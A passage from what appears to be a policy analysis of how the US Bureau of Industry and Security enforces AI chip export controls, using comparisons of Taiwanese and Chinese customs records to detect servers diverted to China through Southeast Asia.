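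BIS has promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications that exporters submit under the January rule. In its paperwork estimate, it expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work for applicants in total, or 17 minutes per application. An exporter could hardly assemble a list of remote users, a description of identity checks and evidence about chip supply in that time.

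Investigations can also stall for reasons other than staffing. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was under investigation for supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that the department delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on November 23, after the reports appeared. As with Ecuador's notices to companies, the problem seems to have been punishing violations rather than detecting them. A foreign operator might reasonably conclude that its chances of avoiding punishment depend on its supplier's connections in Washington.

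BIS could get some of the benefits of matching from records that already exist. Nanos and colleagues compare the customs statistics of Taiwan, where many AI servers are made, with those of China. The value of the servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. This is because Taiwan lists the first country a server goes to, while China lists the country where it was made. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, and China records an import from Taiwan.

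Most of the shipments could be legal, since the figures include ordinary servers that need no license. But Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for the servers recorded under Indonesia and Malaysia, which they argue only AI servers could explain. Using other data as well, they estimate that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million H100s. SemiAnalysis sells its data on chip shipments, and outsiders can't check its private sources, so this estimate is less certain than the customs mismatch.

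The comparison does not require any smuggler, operator or developer to cooperate, because two governments recorded the same goods for their own purposes. BIS can use it to identify which trade routes to investigate. To find the particular data center or customer, BIS would still need records from the companies that sold, housed and rented out the chips.
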